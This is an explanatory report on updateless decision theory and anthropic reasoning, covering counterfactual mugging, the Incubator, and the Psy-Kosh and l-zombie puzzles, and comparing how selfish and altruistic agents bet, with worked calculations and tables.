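An agent whose concern narrows has the same conflict, because the other copy has not seen the offer and the agent's utility function no longer includes that copy. An agent that cares about whoever fits a fixed description takes B at both times, provided the description fits both copies and the agent adds up their welfare. An altruist also takes B at both times, since 2 units are better than 1 whoever gets them.

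The example avoids a common complaint about counterfactual mugging, that the agent is asked to make a sacrifice for somebody who doesn't exist. Here both copies exist in the actual world, and the egoist still disagrees with her earlier self. In the discussion of Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), a commenter compared disagreements between copies to hyperbolic discounting, where someone plans, for example, to save next month's wages and then spends them on payday. The commenter considered it irrational not to commit in advance to caring about one's copies. That is a good reason to make the commitment before the copying, but an egoist who has already woken up with the choice and made no commitment still gets more pleasure from A.

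### Freezing or rewinding

According to Dai, an AI would judge its decision theory by that same theory and modify itself if it found the theory inadequate. A selfish agent that found its values unstable and its concern narrowing would see that further narrowing would only frustrate its current values. It would therefore freeze them by turning itself into an agent with a fixed utility function. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) studied the conditions under which agents keep their properties over time, for several versions of UDT.

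People don't have to judge themselves in this way. Dai wrote that we instead use something mysterious called "normativity" or "philosophy". A person might conclude that it was a mistake to let observations change her values, and correct it by restoring her earlier values. If she restored the values she had before her first observation, she would care about everyone and no longer be selfish.

To see how much the choice matters, suppose Ruth's concern has been narrowing all her life. Yesterday she saw Omega's coin come up tails, and Omega is still waiting for her answer. Tomorrow Omega will toss another coin on the same terms. Today she fixes her values permanently, and from then on she follows the UDT formula.

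| Ruth's choice | Yesterday's coin | Tomorrow's coin | Tomorrow's coin, if a stranger would get the $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze today's values | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |
| Rewind to last week's values | Pays | Pays | Refuses |
| Rewind to before her first observation | Pays | Pays | Pays |

If Ruth freezes her values today, she loses nothing by today's standards. But her answer about yesterday's coin then depends on when she considered the question, because she would have paid if she had frozen her values two days earlier. Rewinding her values to last week avoids this problem for yesterday's coin, but last week is just as arbitrary a date. Rewinding to the beginning isn't arbitrary, but it makes her an altruist, when she only wanted to be a consistent egoist. Reflective consistency can't settle the question, since each option would leave her with values she has no wish to change.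 By her current values, rewinding would only lose her $100, so any argument for it has to rest on something other than those values.

To give the agent a reason not to freeze, one commenter borrowed an idea from Yudkowsky and treated "selfishness" as the name of a goal about which the agent has incomplete information. The agent learns from its observations which person it is, and so whose welfare the goal concerns. Freezing would then be a mistake, because the agent would be stuck with its current best guess. As the commenter thought, this leads back to a fixed utility function, but the agent pays Omega only if it keeps its prior odds between being the winner and being the loser. If it updates those odds after tails, it concludes that its goal was always the loser's welfare and refuses to pay.

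Dai also considered keeping the inconsistent decision theory, which people might justify by saying they value having one that isn't too alien. He concluded only that selfishness may raise as many philosophical problems as altruism. In 2023 he still listed the reflective inconsistency of indexical values (values that depend on who and where one is) among the open problems.

### Caring about one individual

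Nesov replied that Dai seemed to be using "selfish" to mean "not updateless" or "not caring about counterfactuals". In the usual sense, a selfish agent cares about the welfare of a particular individual, and Nesov included that individual's counterfactual instances. He saw no difficulty in giving a reflectively consistent agent such a fixed utility function. For example, a steward of Ruth's money might care only about how Ruth fares, in every world where she might have lived. The steward would pay Omega from Ruth's account, because Ruth would have been $10,000 richer if the coin had landed heads.

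Nesov had specified that the agent would not be the individual it cared about, and Dai did not accept this as selfishness. He meant caring about a particular individual who happens to be oneself. "Not updateless" was his proposed explanation of how people come to do that, not a definition. Somebody then asked whether it would matter if the agent were travelling in a backpack on the person it cared about. It makes no difference in the mugging. If the steward can value Ruth's welfare in both worlds, Ruth can adopt the same utility function and will then pay for the same reason.

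Another reply to Dai's question of how a brain could represent its owner without a description was that an agent can point to itself. A computer can store a number that marks a position in a file. The number doesn't describe the data, and it would lead to different data on a machine with different files, but it works as long as it stays on its own computer, even if someone moves the whole machine. In the same way, "the person located where this agent is" picks out Ruth when Ruth is the agent. Any further detail can come from her memory and from watching how she behaves.

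Pointing explains how Ruth could be selfish from birth, but it doesn't determine what she does when Omega asks for money. If the pointer refers to the winner in the heads world and the loser in the tails world, she cares about both and pays. If she first sees tails, then works out whom the pointer refers to and applies that answer to every world, she cares only about the loser and refuses. Copying creates another difficulty, because each copy's pointer refers only to that copy, so the one with the choice takes A. It would take B only if its way of referring to itself also covered the other copy.

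### Egoists and altruists in the same mugging

Nesov's reply makes it possible to separate selfishness from indifference to other worlds. The table below, whose arrangement is original to this report, does so for a counterfactual mugging with an ordinary coin and a single real world. All four agents have seen tails and use the UDT formula with prior odds and utility linear in dollars. The egoists regard their counterfactual selves as themselves. Omega has no use for money, so an altruist counts the $100 as a loss and the $10,000 as a gain.

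| | Indexed to the actual world: only tails counts | Not indexed: both worlds count |
|---|---|---|
| Egoist | Paying is worth −$50: refuses | Paying is worth $4,950: pays |
| Altruist | Paying is worth −$50: refuses | Paying is worth $4,950: pays |

Whether the agent refuses depends on whether its values are indexed to the actual world, not on whether it is altruistic. An agent that cares about both worlds makes the same choice whether the money goes to itself or to a hospital. An egoist that thought of the winner as someone else would refuse even without such an index, but so would an altruist that didn't care about the winner.

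Dai's charge of inconsistency therefore applies to some altruists and not to all egoists. An altruist who cares about everyone in whichever world is actual stops caring about the heads world when she sees tails, so before the toss she would pay to bind herself, just as Dai's selfish agents would. An egoist who still cares about how she would have fared after heads has no such conflict in the mugging. In the copying example, caring only about the actual world makes no difference, because both copies live in it. An altruist there takes B, and an egoist's choice depends on whether she counts the other copy as herself.

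## Bets by selfish and altruistic agents, 2011 to 2014

In the copying example, the egoist exists before the copies do, so she can say in advance what she hopes they will choose. The philosopher Nick Bostrom devised a case, the Incubator, in which nobody exists in advance. In an otherwise empty world, a machine tosses a fair coin. After heads it creates one person, and after tails it creates two, in separate cells that look the same. Nobody can tell whether anyone else exists. The machine offers each person a ticket that costs x dollars and pays $1 if the coin came up tails. The problem is to find the most that someone in a cell should pay.

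The answer depends on her values, particularly how she values worlds that do not contain her. In what follows, utility is linear in dollars and the machine has no welfare for an altruist to consider. The two people who exist after tails think so alike that they either both buy or both refuse.

### Two probabilities of tails

Anthropic reasoning is reasoning from the fact that one exists. Two rules for it give different probabilities in the Incubator:

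- Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), a person keeps the coin's ordinary odds and treats herself as a random pick from the people in whichever world is actual. Her probability of tails is 1/2.
- Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), she treats herself as a random pick from everyone who might have existed. That means one person under heads and two under tails, all equally likely, so her probability of tails is 2/3.

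It would be natural to expect her to pay 1/2 under SSA and 2/3 under SIA. But as Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, pointed out, a probability is not enough to fix what she does. She also needs a view on whether her decision counts for one ticket or two. A CDT agent counts only the ticket she buys herself, because she doesn't cause the other purchase. An EDT agent counts both, because her buying is evidence that the other person buys too. For an altruist who wants the total winnings to be as large as possible, the highest acceptable prices are these:

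| | Counts one ticket (CDT) | Counts both tickets after tails (EDT) |
|---|---|---|
| SSA: tails has probability 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| SIA: tails has probability 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/5 |

An altruist who pays up to 2/3 may therefore be a CDT agent using SIA or an EDT agent using SSA, and nobody could tell which from her bets. Armstrong concluded that probability was the wrong tool for such cases and tried to find the right decision without it.

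### Anthropic decision theory

Armstrong's anthropic decision theory (ADT) uses only the coin's ordinary odds, the agent's utility function and the links between decisions. A link restricts which combinations of choices two agents can make, and it is self-confirming if their belief in it makes it true. For example, two identical people who believe that they will choose alike will do so. A belief that they will choose differently is not self-confirming, because they will still choose alike. An ADT agent accepts any self-confirming link with others who would accept it too, and then maximises expected utility using the ordinary odds. Armstrong described the theory as UDT applied to anthropic problems.

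A total altruist adds up everyone's winnings. If everyone who exists buys, the total is −x after heads and 2(1 − x) after tails:

0.5(−x) + 0.5 × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 1.5x.

This is positive while x is below 2/3. An average altruist divides the winnings by the number of people, which removes the factor of 2:

0.5(−x) + 0.5(1 − x) = 0.5 − x.

She pays up to 1/2. The two altruists thus bet as though they held different probabilities of tails, although both calculations use even odds.

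In the mugging, an agent can ask what it would have committed to before the toss, but the people in the Incubator did not exist then. Armstrong dealt with this by comparing the Incubator with the better-known Sleeping Beauty problem, in which researchers wake a woman once if a coin comes up heads and twice if it comes up tails, and a drug makes her forget the earlier waking. She exists before the toss and can decide how her later selves should bet. Armstrong assumed that how a problem came about makes no difference to the right choice, so people whom the machine has just made should bet as if they were copies of someone who had planned ahead.

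The average altruist's price of 1/2 holds only if no one exists outside the experiment. If she also cares about Ω people outside it, buying raises the average by 2(1 − x)/(2 + Ω) after tails and lowers it by x/(1 + Ω) after heads. With eight outsiders, the highest price rises from 0.50 to about 0.64, and as Ω grows it approaches the total altruist's 2/3. How she should bet therefore depends on distant people whom the bet cannot affect. Critics of SSA similarly complain that its probabilities depend on which people one counts as possible selves.

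### The egoist's price

Two altruists in neighbouring cells share a goal, but two egoists each want the money for themselves, so an outsider couldn't plan for both egoists simply by adopting their goal. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic Decision Theory IV*, therefore added the principle that agents should decide alike in two situations with the same set-up, the same possible linked decisions and the same utilities for each. An egoist who buys gets −x after heads and 1 − x after tails. Those are also the average altruist's utilities, so Armstrong inferred that the egoist pays up to 1/2.

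A commenter, Manfred, challenged the principle with a counterexample in which a second coin toss splits the possibilities into four equally likely worlds. One of the two heads worlds has nobody in it, and the other three worlds have one person each. There are still three possible people, two of them under tails, and each has the same possible gains and losses as before. But an average altruist now values buying at 0.25(−x) + 0.25(0) + 0.5(1 − x), and so pays up to 2/3. Armstrong responded by tightening "the same set-up" to require the same possible worlds with the same number of people in each. This blocks the counterexample but makes the principle look less like a general truth about rational choice.

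Wei Dai asked what happens when an egoist learns that she is in Room 1, where the machine always puts the only person after heads. Armstrong answered for a ticket that pays $1 on heads. Before she knows her room, she can plan to buy if she turns out to be in Room 1. After heads she will certainly be there and gain 1 − x. After tails she has an even chance of being in Room 2 instead, so she loses x/2 on average. The plan is worth

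0.5(1 − x) + 0.5(−x/2) = 0.5 − 0.75x,

and she approves of it at any price below 2/3. Once she knows that she is in Room 1, the loss after tails is all hers. Buying is worth 0.5 − x, and she refuses to pay more than 1/2.

Armstrong explained that the news changes her utility as well as her information. Her utility in the tails world used to be the average of what the two occupants got, and now it is only what the occupant of Room 1 gets. At 60 cents, she plans to buy and then refuses. Someone could exploit this by selling her a plan and then charging her to abandon it. She has the same problem as the agent in *Where do selfish values come from?* whose concern narrows as it learns.

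Dai thought the answer of 1/2 was wrong even without copying. In Dai's example, an experimenter takes 100 people off the street, tosses a coin, tells 99 of them how it landed and tells the other one the opposite. If you hear "heads", you should pay up to 99 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads. But if you average over everyone who might be you, meaning everyone who heard "heads", you pay only 50 cents. This is because, at a ticket price of x dollars, their average gain is 1 − x in the heads world, while the one misinformed person loses x in the tails world. Armstrong replied that an average altruist who counts all 100 people pays the correct 99 cents. Dai answered that an egoist averages only over the people she might be. Armstrong provisionally responded that the egoist must also allow for the fact that hearing "heads" is much likelier in the heads world. That would give 99 cents in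 this example, but in the Incubator a similar allowance would favour 2/3, because any given person is likelier to exist after tails.

### A gnome in each cell

Beluga (2014), in *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, argued for 2/3 directly. Imagine that each cell contains a gnome who is there before the toss and doesn't know which cell it is in. If a person appears, the gnome adopts that person's goals and advises her. The coin and the gnome's location give four equally likely cases. After tails, a person appears in its cell wherever it is. After heads, one appears only if the gnome is in cell 1. Beluga's gnome therefore expects advice to buy to be worth

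0.25(0) + 0.25(−x) + 0.5(1 − x) = 0.5 − 0.75x

to the person it serves, so it tells an egoist to pay up to 2/3. The gnome's own existence is never in doubt. It gets from even odds to a 2/3 probability of tails by ordinary updating on the arrival of a person, and Beluga saw no reason for a selfish person to ignore its advice.

For altruists, though, the gnome's advice looked wrong. If the gnome updates when a person arrives and counts both tickets after tails, it tells a total altruist to pay up to 4/5 and an average altruist up to 2/3, while UDT's prices are 2/3 and 1/2. Beluga traced the difference to the gnome in the empty cell. If the people will be altruists, that gnome can already share their goals and care about what the person in the other cell loses, but if they will be egoists, it has nobody to care about.

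Armstrong suspected that the gnomes were changing the problem. He imagined that the machine always creates two people, but that after heads one of them has a void ticket and can neither win nor lose. Average altruists would then pay up to 2/3, because the extra person halves the average loss after heads. Beluga replied that adding a gnome is different from adding a person, since only people's welfare counts toward the average.

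Armstrong then supposed that a gnome in an empty cell shares the interests of the nearest person. Such a gnome counts a loss of x after heads whether or not its own cell is occupied, so it advises an egoist to pay no more than 1/2. A commenter objected that the egoist shouldn't take this advice, because the gnome cares about a world that she doesn't care about. By this point the gnomes added little to the argument, since each one's advice followed from what it cared about when its cell was empty, and Armstrong proposed dropping them.

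### Counting only worlds that contain oneself

The same commenter put the issue in symbols. Let F be any utility function. The operator I turns it into an indexed version:

IF(w) = F(w) if the agent exists in world w, and 0 if she does not.

Call the two possible people Ann and Bea. Tails creates both of them, and heads creates one or the other with equal chance. There are three worlds: both exist (probability 1/2), Ann is alone (1/4) or Bea is alone (1/4). Suppose Ann is a total altruist who is indifferent to worlds without her. She gives Bea's lonely loss a value of 0, and for her the policy of buying is worth

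0.25(0) + 0.25(−x) + 2 × 0.5(1 − x) = 1 − 1.25x.

She pays up to 4/5. For an indexed average altruist, the factor of 2 disappears, which leaves 0.5 − 0.75x, so the highest price she pays is 2/3. Indexing makes no difference to Beluga's egoist, because she never gets anything in a world that doesn't contain her.

Ann's price would be the same if she gave worlds without her any constant value C instead of 0, because this would add 0.25C to the value of both buying and refusing. The constant matters only where a choice affects whether she exists.

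| Agent | Value of buying | Highest price | Value of buying at $0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total altruist | 1 − 1.5x | 2/3 | −$0.125 |
| Average altruist | 0.5 − x | 1/2 | −$0.25 |
| Egoist, on Armstrong's 2011 argument | 0.5 − x | 1/2 | −$0.25 |
| Egoist, on Beluga's argument | 0.5 − 0.75x | 2/3 | −$0.0625 |
| Indexed total altruist | 1 − 1.25x | 4/5 | +$0.0625 |
| Indexed average altruist | 0.5 − 0.75x | 2/3 | −$0.0625 |

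At 75 cents, only the indexed total altruist buys. One person loses 75 cents after heads, and two people gain 25 cents each after tails. The expected change in the total is 0.5 × (−0.75) + 0.5 × 0.50 = −$0.125, so a policy that Ann and Bea both favour leaves people poorer on average. Each of them ignores a loss that the other suffers alone, but counts both people's winnings after tails. Adding their utility functions together therefore counts a dollar lost after heads once and a dollar won after tails twice.

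Adding up the indexed functions of everyone who might exist multiplies each world's value by the number of people in it. An average multiplied by the number of people is the total, so the indexed average altruist pays 2/3, the same as an ordinary total altruist. The indexed total altruist pays 4/5, because multiplying the total by the number of people gives tails even more weight.

Another of Armstrong's arguments for the egoist's price of 1/2 also depends on how the world where Bea is alone is counted. He modelled egoism as an even mixture of total altruism and hatred, where a hater wants to gain money and wants the other person to lose it. After tails, the two people's gains cancel out for a hater, so she has no reason to buy the ticket. Mixing her with a total altruist should then give a price below 2/3. If the hater counts a loss of x in both heads worlds, the mixture's expected value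 is ½[(1 − 1.5x) − 0.5x] = 0.5 − x, which gives a price of 1/2. But if Ann is the hater and Bea is alone, Ann should be pleased that Bea loses. Her gain of x in that world offsets her loss of x in the world where she is alone, so she doesn't care about the price. The mixture's expected value is then ½(1 − 1.5x), and the egoist pays up to 2/3.

Beluga's price has the same awkward consequence as SIA. If tails creates a million people, each of them is a million times more likely to exist after tails than after heads, so Beluga's egoist would pay 99.9999 cents for the ticket. She would bet heavily that her universe is crowded before looking at it. Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher" objection to SIA is about this kind of confidence. Beluga accepted that the objection could be applied to egoists who pay 2/3 but did not think it very strong.

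### Ten people and a donation

Beluga compared the gnome's mistaken advice to altruists with a puzzle by the LessWrong user Psy-Kosh, in which everyone exists from the start. In the version in *Has anyone solved Psy-kosh's non-anthropic problem*, ten people want to help children in Africa. They go to separate rooms, and the organiser tosses a coin. After heads, one of them, chosen at random, becomes a "decider". After tails, nine of them do. Each person learns only her own status, and each decider answers "yea" or "nay". If all the deciders say "yea", the organiser gives a charity $100 after heads or $1,000 after tails. If they all say "nay", the charity gets $700 either way. If they disagree, it gets nothing.

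Beforehand, a policy of "yea" is worth 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 100 = $550, so the group should agree on "nay", which is worth $700. Now suppose you learn that you are a decider. This is nine times as likely after tails as after heads, so you give tails a probability of 0.9. "Yea" now seems to be worth 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100 = $910, so you want to break the agreement.

The challenge in the post was to find the error in the second calculation, and "UDT forces the first answer" did not count as a solution. Some commenters blamed the assumption that the other deciders will switch too. If the others keep to "nay", a lone switcher gets the charity $100 when she is the only decider and nothing otherwise, an average of $10. But the deciders may all reason alike, and then the assumption is correct. Another proposal was to divide responsibility for the donation among the deciders. "Yea" is then worth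 0.9 × 1,000/9 + 0.1 × 100 = $110 and "nay" is worth 0.9 × 700/9 + 0.1 × 700 = $140. This correctly restores the original plan, but the proposal needs some reason for dividing a donation that every decider wants in full.

The explanation closest to UDT concerns the people who are not deciders. If you are not one, the coin probably came up heads, and a policy of "yea" is worth only 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1,000 = $190 to the charity. Beforehand, you had an even chance of being a decider, and the average of $910 and $190 is the original $550. By updating, a decider leaves out the cases in which she would have wanted everyone to say "nay". One commenter wondered whether it made sense to look for an error here, any more than in a refusal to pay Omega. On that view, the calculations are correct, but it is a mistake to base the choice on them.

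Like the person who is not a decider, the gnome in an empty cell cares about the outcome but drops out of the calculation when somebody updates. Suppose instead that each participant cares about the donation only if she is a decider. Before the toss, "yea" is worth 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 1,000 = $455 to her and "nay" is worth $350. (The same figures came up in the discussion of Armstrong's 2011 post, for a version in which deciders keep the money.) Once she knows that she is a decider, both values double, to $910 and $700, so she still prefers "yea".

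### Whether the indexed altruist rejects UDT

Ann, too, keeps the same preference. By the prior, buying is worth 1 − 1.25x to her as an indexed total altruist. When she notices that she exists, she can rule out the world where Bea is alone, and the probabilities of the other two rise to 1/3 and 2/3. Buying is now worth

(1/3)(−x) + (2/3) × 2(1 − x) = 4/3 − (5/3)x,

which is the earlier value divided by 3/4, her prior chance of existing. Her highest price is 4/5 before and after. She has no reason to wish that she had bound herself, because updating removes only a world to which she had already given no weight.

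An altruist who values every world but updates on her own existence, while still counting both tickets, also pays up to 4/5. By her own values, the best policy is to pay no more than 2/3, so at 75 cents her updating costs her 12.5 cents in expectation. She rejects UDT, while Ann makes the same purchase by following UDT with a different utility function that has a fixed index. Their purchases look the same, but at 75 cents the altruist would want a creator to make her someone who refuses the ticket, while Ann would want to be made someone who buys it.

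Ann's index also differs from caring only about the actual world. It excludes only worlds that never contain her. In counterfactual mugging she exists whichever way the coin lands, so she counts both outcomes and pays Omega.

Commenting on Beluga's post, Armstrong at first doubted that Ann differed from an ordinary total altruist. He argued that in every world where Ann exists, the two agree about how good that world is, and that neither would object to swapping utility functions with the other. The commenter replied that UDT uses the values of all the worlds that a linked decision affects, and that the purchase Bea makes alone is part of the same linked decision. An ordinary total altruist who took on Ann's values would start buying at 75 cents, which is a loss by her original values, so she should object to the swap.

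A technical obstacle remains. UDT chooses one policy to maximise one utility function. Ann and Bea reason identically from identical evidence, but Ann's function gives her own lonely loss a value of −x and Bea's a value of 0, and Bea's function does the reverse. The commenter conceded that "UDT proper" does not apply to them, and relied instead on the symmetry between their situations and the link between their choices. One could also give both of them the sum of their functions, which is the total welfare in a world multiplied by the number of people in it. That is a single fixed function, and a UDT agent that maximised it would pay up to 4/5. It is a strange thing to value, since a dollar each for two people counts for four times as much as a dollar for one person alone. But nothing about it is inconsistent. (Later defenders of updating dispute whether an agent should count linked purchases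 in this way at all.)

### Armstrong's second answer

Beluga then argued the other side, defending an egoist who pays Omega but bets at no more than 1/2 in the Incubator. In the mugging, the winner and the loser both developed from one earlier person, and their connection to her makes them the same self. No such person connects Ann to whoever might have been in her cell had the coin landed differently, so the egoist has no more reason to identify with that stranger than with the person next door. Beluga asked whether this egoist was mistaken, or whether the everyday idea of selfishness doesn't cover such cases.

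Armstrong chose the latter in a post of 27 October 2014, "'Solving' selfishness for UDT". He conceded that the argument for 2/3, as the commenter had refined it, was solid and did not need gnomes. An egoist who is indifferent to worlds without her pays up to 2/3, so his 2011 claim that selfish agents pay 1/2 could not hold for all of them. But he did not concede that 2/3 was the correct price for egoists in general. The machine makes strictly identical people, and "Ann" and "Bea" are only labels. An egoist could reasonably see no difference between existing alone and an exact copy of her existing alone. She would then count a loss of x in both heads worlds and pay up to 1/2.

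The two egoists disagree about one entry, the value to Ann of Bea's buying a ticket when Bea is alone. It is 0 for the egoist who pays 2/3 and −x for the one who pays 1/2. Both have complete and consistent utility functions. Armstrong held that ordinary selfishness is only a partial description that works where each person has a single future and no copies, and that either function extends it to stranger cases. In his 2017 paper, he called the egoist who pays 2/3 "physically" selfish and the one who pays 1/2 "psychologically" selfish. A psychologically selfish egoist would happily use a teleporter that builds a copy of her elsewhere and destroys the original, while a physically selfish one might refuse.

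One commenter thought Armstrong had moved too fast from saying that both extend the ordinary idea to saying that neither is correct. People who agree that sparrows and pigeons are birds may disagree when they first see a penguin, and one side may still have the better case. Another commenter described an egoist who averages over the people she might be. She would pay only 1/2 while she doesn't know whether she is Ann or Bea, but she knows she would pay 2/3 once she found out, whichever she turned out to be. Armstrong replied that this agent averages like one of his egoists and, like the other, ignores worlds that don't contain her. He doubted that any utility function over worlds describes her.

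The post left open what an egoist should do if her values change as she learns. Armstrong gave the example of a CDT agent who cares about all her future selves but not about other copies of her. After a duplication, she disagrees with her earlier self, just as the egoist in the copying example does. Dai asked whether the post was meant to answer his 2011 questions about freezing or rewinding such values. Armstrong said it was not, and that he would address them later, but a reader who looked for the sequel could not find one.

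## Altruists indifferent to worlds without them, 2014

Armstrong thought that Ann and Bea, who did not exist before the coin toss, should bet as if they had planned ahead. In 2010, Benja Fallenstein had defended a view on which they have no reason to bet that way. On that view, you should pay Omega only if somebody once had a reason to make you the kind of person who pays.

Fallenstein later illustrated the view with a counterfactual mugging in which the coin is very old. With the usual stakes, Omega asks you for $100 and says it tossed the coin a million years ago. Had the coin landed the other way, Omega would have turned the sky green and paid your counterpart there $10,000, provided it predicted that you would pay under a blue sky. If the prior gives the two colours even odds, paying has the usual expected value of $4,950. But the sky has been blue all your life and for everyone who lived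 before you. Anyone who could have committed you to paying could already see from the sky that you had lost the toss, so the commitment was worth −$100. Fallenstein concluded that you should refuse.

The original example, in Fallenstein's *Self-modification is the correct justification for updateless decision theory* (2010), had higher stakes. It was a response to Wei Dai's *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News* (2010), which argued that if a catastrophe may wipe out humanity, we should choose to have it later, even if the earlier date has already passed. In Fallenstein's example, somebody builds an AI, and Omega offers it a button. A million years ago, Omega calculated a distant digit of pi, used in place of a coin flip, and predicted whether the AI would press the button.

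| The AI's policy | If the digit is even | If the digit is odd |
|---|---|---|
| Press | Omega spares Earth and turns the star Alpha Centauri purple | Humanity lives for a million years, then the button destroys it |
| Don't press | Omega destroyed Earth a million years ago | Humanity lives on |

Under the prior, either policy gives humanity a 50% chance of lasting survival, and pressing adds a million years if things go badly, so the AI should press. But the builder is alive and can see that Alpha Centauri isn't purple, so she knows the digit is odd. Fallenstein wrote that if she builds an AI that presses, it "wins big in a certain logically impossible world, and destroys humanity".

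Fallenstein still thought that people should commit to paying in future muggings. Suppose Omega charges $1 before the toss to take part. At that point, paying $1 now and $100 after tails is worth $4,949 on average, but after tails, keeping the $100 is better. An agent that does whatever looks best at each moment pays the $1 and then refuses to pay the $100. Since Omega predicts the refusal, the agent gets nothing for its dollar. Fallenstein called acting on yesterday's knowledge the best of the bad alternatives, but saw no such case for acting on what a counterfactual person would have known a million years ago.

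Dai asked how to build an AI that behaves this way. Fallenstein suggested giving it a prior in which a purple Alpha Centauri is already improbable. The AI would then follow UDT, but with a prior that dates from when it was built. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* later used the name "Son of X" for an agent that followed an updating theory X until it modified itself. Its commitments depend on what X endorsed at that moment, just as Ruth's answer to Omega depended on when she froze her values.

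### Doubts about the 2010 argument

Commenters questioned whether the builder could use her own existence as evidence. Fallenstein offered a simpler case. If Omega destroyed the solar system after heads and did nothing after tails, anyone still alive can surely infer tails. One commenter agreed, but only because nobody's choice in that case affects who exists. The inference is no longer safe when a choice does affect who exists.

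In the commenter's example, Omega, who is never wrong, tells you that it has predicted you will give it $100, and that it would have given you $100 if you were going to refuse. You should obviously refuse. To be someone whom Omega pays, you have to be ready to refuse even after hearing this, so you can't take the announcement as proof that you will pay. Another commenter argued that Omega predicts what the AI would do if a conscious human had built it, so the reasoning Omega examines includes "my builder exists, so Earth survived" whether or not Earth survived.

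A commenter in 2014 raised a different problem, that you can know the sky is blue without knowing what this implies. Until Omega explains its arrangement, you don't know that blue is the losing colour. If you think blue is as likely to win as to lose, a commitment to pay whenever your own colour loses is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, even while you are looking at the sky. People born under a blue sky would thus have had the incentive that Fallenstein said they always lacked, at least for arrangements in which the colours' roles could as easily have been reversed.

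### L-zombies

By 2014, Fallenstein had decided that you should pay even under the blue sky, partly because of people who could have existed but never do. Philosophers use "zombie" for an imagined being that behaves exactly like a person but has no conscious experience. Fallenstein's "l-zombie" (logical zombie) has no body either. It is a program that would reproduce all of a person's thoughts if it were run, but nothing ever runs it. Mathematics fixes what those thoughts would be, including "I exist", but nobody has them.

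Fallenstein did not claim that there are l-zombies, and thought it likelier that the universe is large enough to contain every possible human brain. Fallenstein asked how people should reason if there were some. Noticing that you are conscious doesn't show that you aren't an l-zombie, because an l-zombie's reasoning includes the same step. But if you refuse to take that step, you have to conclude that you are almost certainly an l-zombie, since a small universe contains only a tiny share of all possible minds.

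Fallenstein found this conclusion unacceptable and suggested letting everyone reason "I am conscious, so I exist". The l-zombies will be wrong, but everyone who experiences the thought will be right. This is usually harmless, because an l-zombie's decisions don't affect anything real.

Omega's prediction is an exception. If the coin had turned the sky green, the version of you that grew up under a blue sky would be an l-zombie. Omega could still work out whether that version would pay $100 if asked, without running a simulation detailed enough to be conscious, and would pay out the $10,000 only if the answer was yes. An l-zombie that reasons "I exist, so the sky is blue, so I should refuse" therefore costs a real person $10,000. You and the l-zombie reason in the same way, so you can't refuse only when you are real. Under the prior, a policy of refusing does $4,950 worse on average than a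 policy of paying, and Fallenstein now thought this a good reason to pay.

The argument does not require a predictor. In *SUDT*, Fallenstein applied it to Psy-Kosh's charity puzzle. Suppose the coin comes up heads and the organiser makes somebody else the only decider. The version of you that learns it is a decider is then an l-zombie. But the real decider reasons exactly as that version would and reaches the same answer. Therefore, when you learn that you are a decider, you can't ignore the worlds in which the organiser chose someone else.

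Fallenstein kept this rule for choosing separate from the question of what to believe. In Fallenstein's preferred version of the mugging, Omega's coin had only a 1/1,000 chance of heads but has come up heads anyway. Omega will now save humanity or destroy it, whichever you choose. If the coin had come up tails, Omega would have saved humanity only if it predicted that you would choose destruction after heads. Under the prior, humanity has a 99.9% chance of survival if your policy is to choose destruction and a 0.1% chance if your policy is to choose rescue. Fallenstein thought you should choose destruction and be deeply sad about it. If you were cheerful because your policy had probably saved humanity, the only conscious person feeling that cheer would be in the world that is about to end.

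But if you believe that the coin came up heads, the weight of 0.999 on tails has to measure how much you care about the people in the other world, as it can in Dai's original theory. Fallenstein acknowledged that the argument depends on an assumption about values, and asked what an l-zombie that could influence the real world would want. Fallenstein's answer was "I definitely don't completely stop caring."

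An altruist could easily agree, but an egoist has less reason to. An l-zombie has no welfare, and the person who would get the $10,000 grew up in a different world. Beluga's egoist, who pays in the ordinary mugging, would refuse in this one because she and that person share no earlier self.

### The button case

Fallenstein had been replying to a commenter on *SUDT* who suggested that an agent might not care about worlds it isn't in. This amounts to the indexing operator of the previous section, and Fallenstein tested it on a case where the agent's choice affects where it finds itself.

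Omega kidnapped you in 2014 and kept you in suspension until 2100. You wake up, and Omega hands you a button that does nothing except cost you a small loss if you press it. (The original harm was far worse, but Fallenstein later agreed that a small loss makes the point just as well.) Omega would have woken you in any event, but it gives you the button in only two situations:

- Humanity survived, and Omega predicted that you would press.
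- Humanity died out, and Omega predicted that you would not press.

Omega's prediction had no influence on whether humanity survived, and pressing can't change it now. But if you press, Omega probably foresaw this, so humanity probably survived.

Suppose survival and extinction have equal prior probability, survival is worth 1,000, the loss is 1, and Omega's prediction is wrong 1% of the time. The possibilities are then:

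| What happens | Chance if you press | Value if you press | Chance if you don't | Value if you don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survived, you get the button | 0.495 | 999 | 0.005 | 1,000 |
| Humanity survived, no button | 0.005 | 1,000 | 0.495 | 1,000 |
| Humanity died out, you get the button | 0.005 | −1 | 0.495 | 0 |
| Humanity died out, no button | 0.495 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |

UDT uses all four rows. Pressing is worth 0.495 × 999 + 0.005 × 1,000 + 0.005 × (−1) = 499.5, and not pressing is worth 500. The difference of 0.5 is the loss of 1 multiplied by the 0.5 chance that you get the button.

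Naive updating, as Fallenstein called it, discards the rows in which you have no button and rescales the remaining chances separately for each policy. If you press, the chance that humanity survived is 0.495/0.5 = 0.99, so pressing is worth 0.99 × 999 + 0.01 × (−1) = 989. If you don't press, that chance is 0.01, so not pressing is worth 10.

An agent that ignores the worlds where it has no button keeps the prior probabilities but gives those worlds a value of 0. Pressing is then worth 494.5 and not pressing is worth 5.

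| Rule | Pressing | Not pressing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDT | 499.5 | 500 | Don't press |
| Naive updating | 989 | 10 | Press |
| Ignoring worlds where you lack the button | 494.5 | 5 | Press |

Naive updating and ignoring worlds agree because your chance of getting the button is 0.5 under either policy. Rescaling therefore doubles the value of both policies and leaves their order unchanged.

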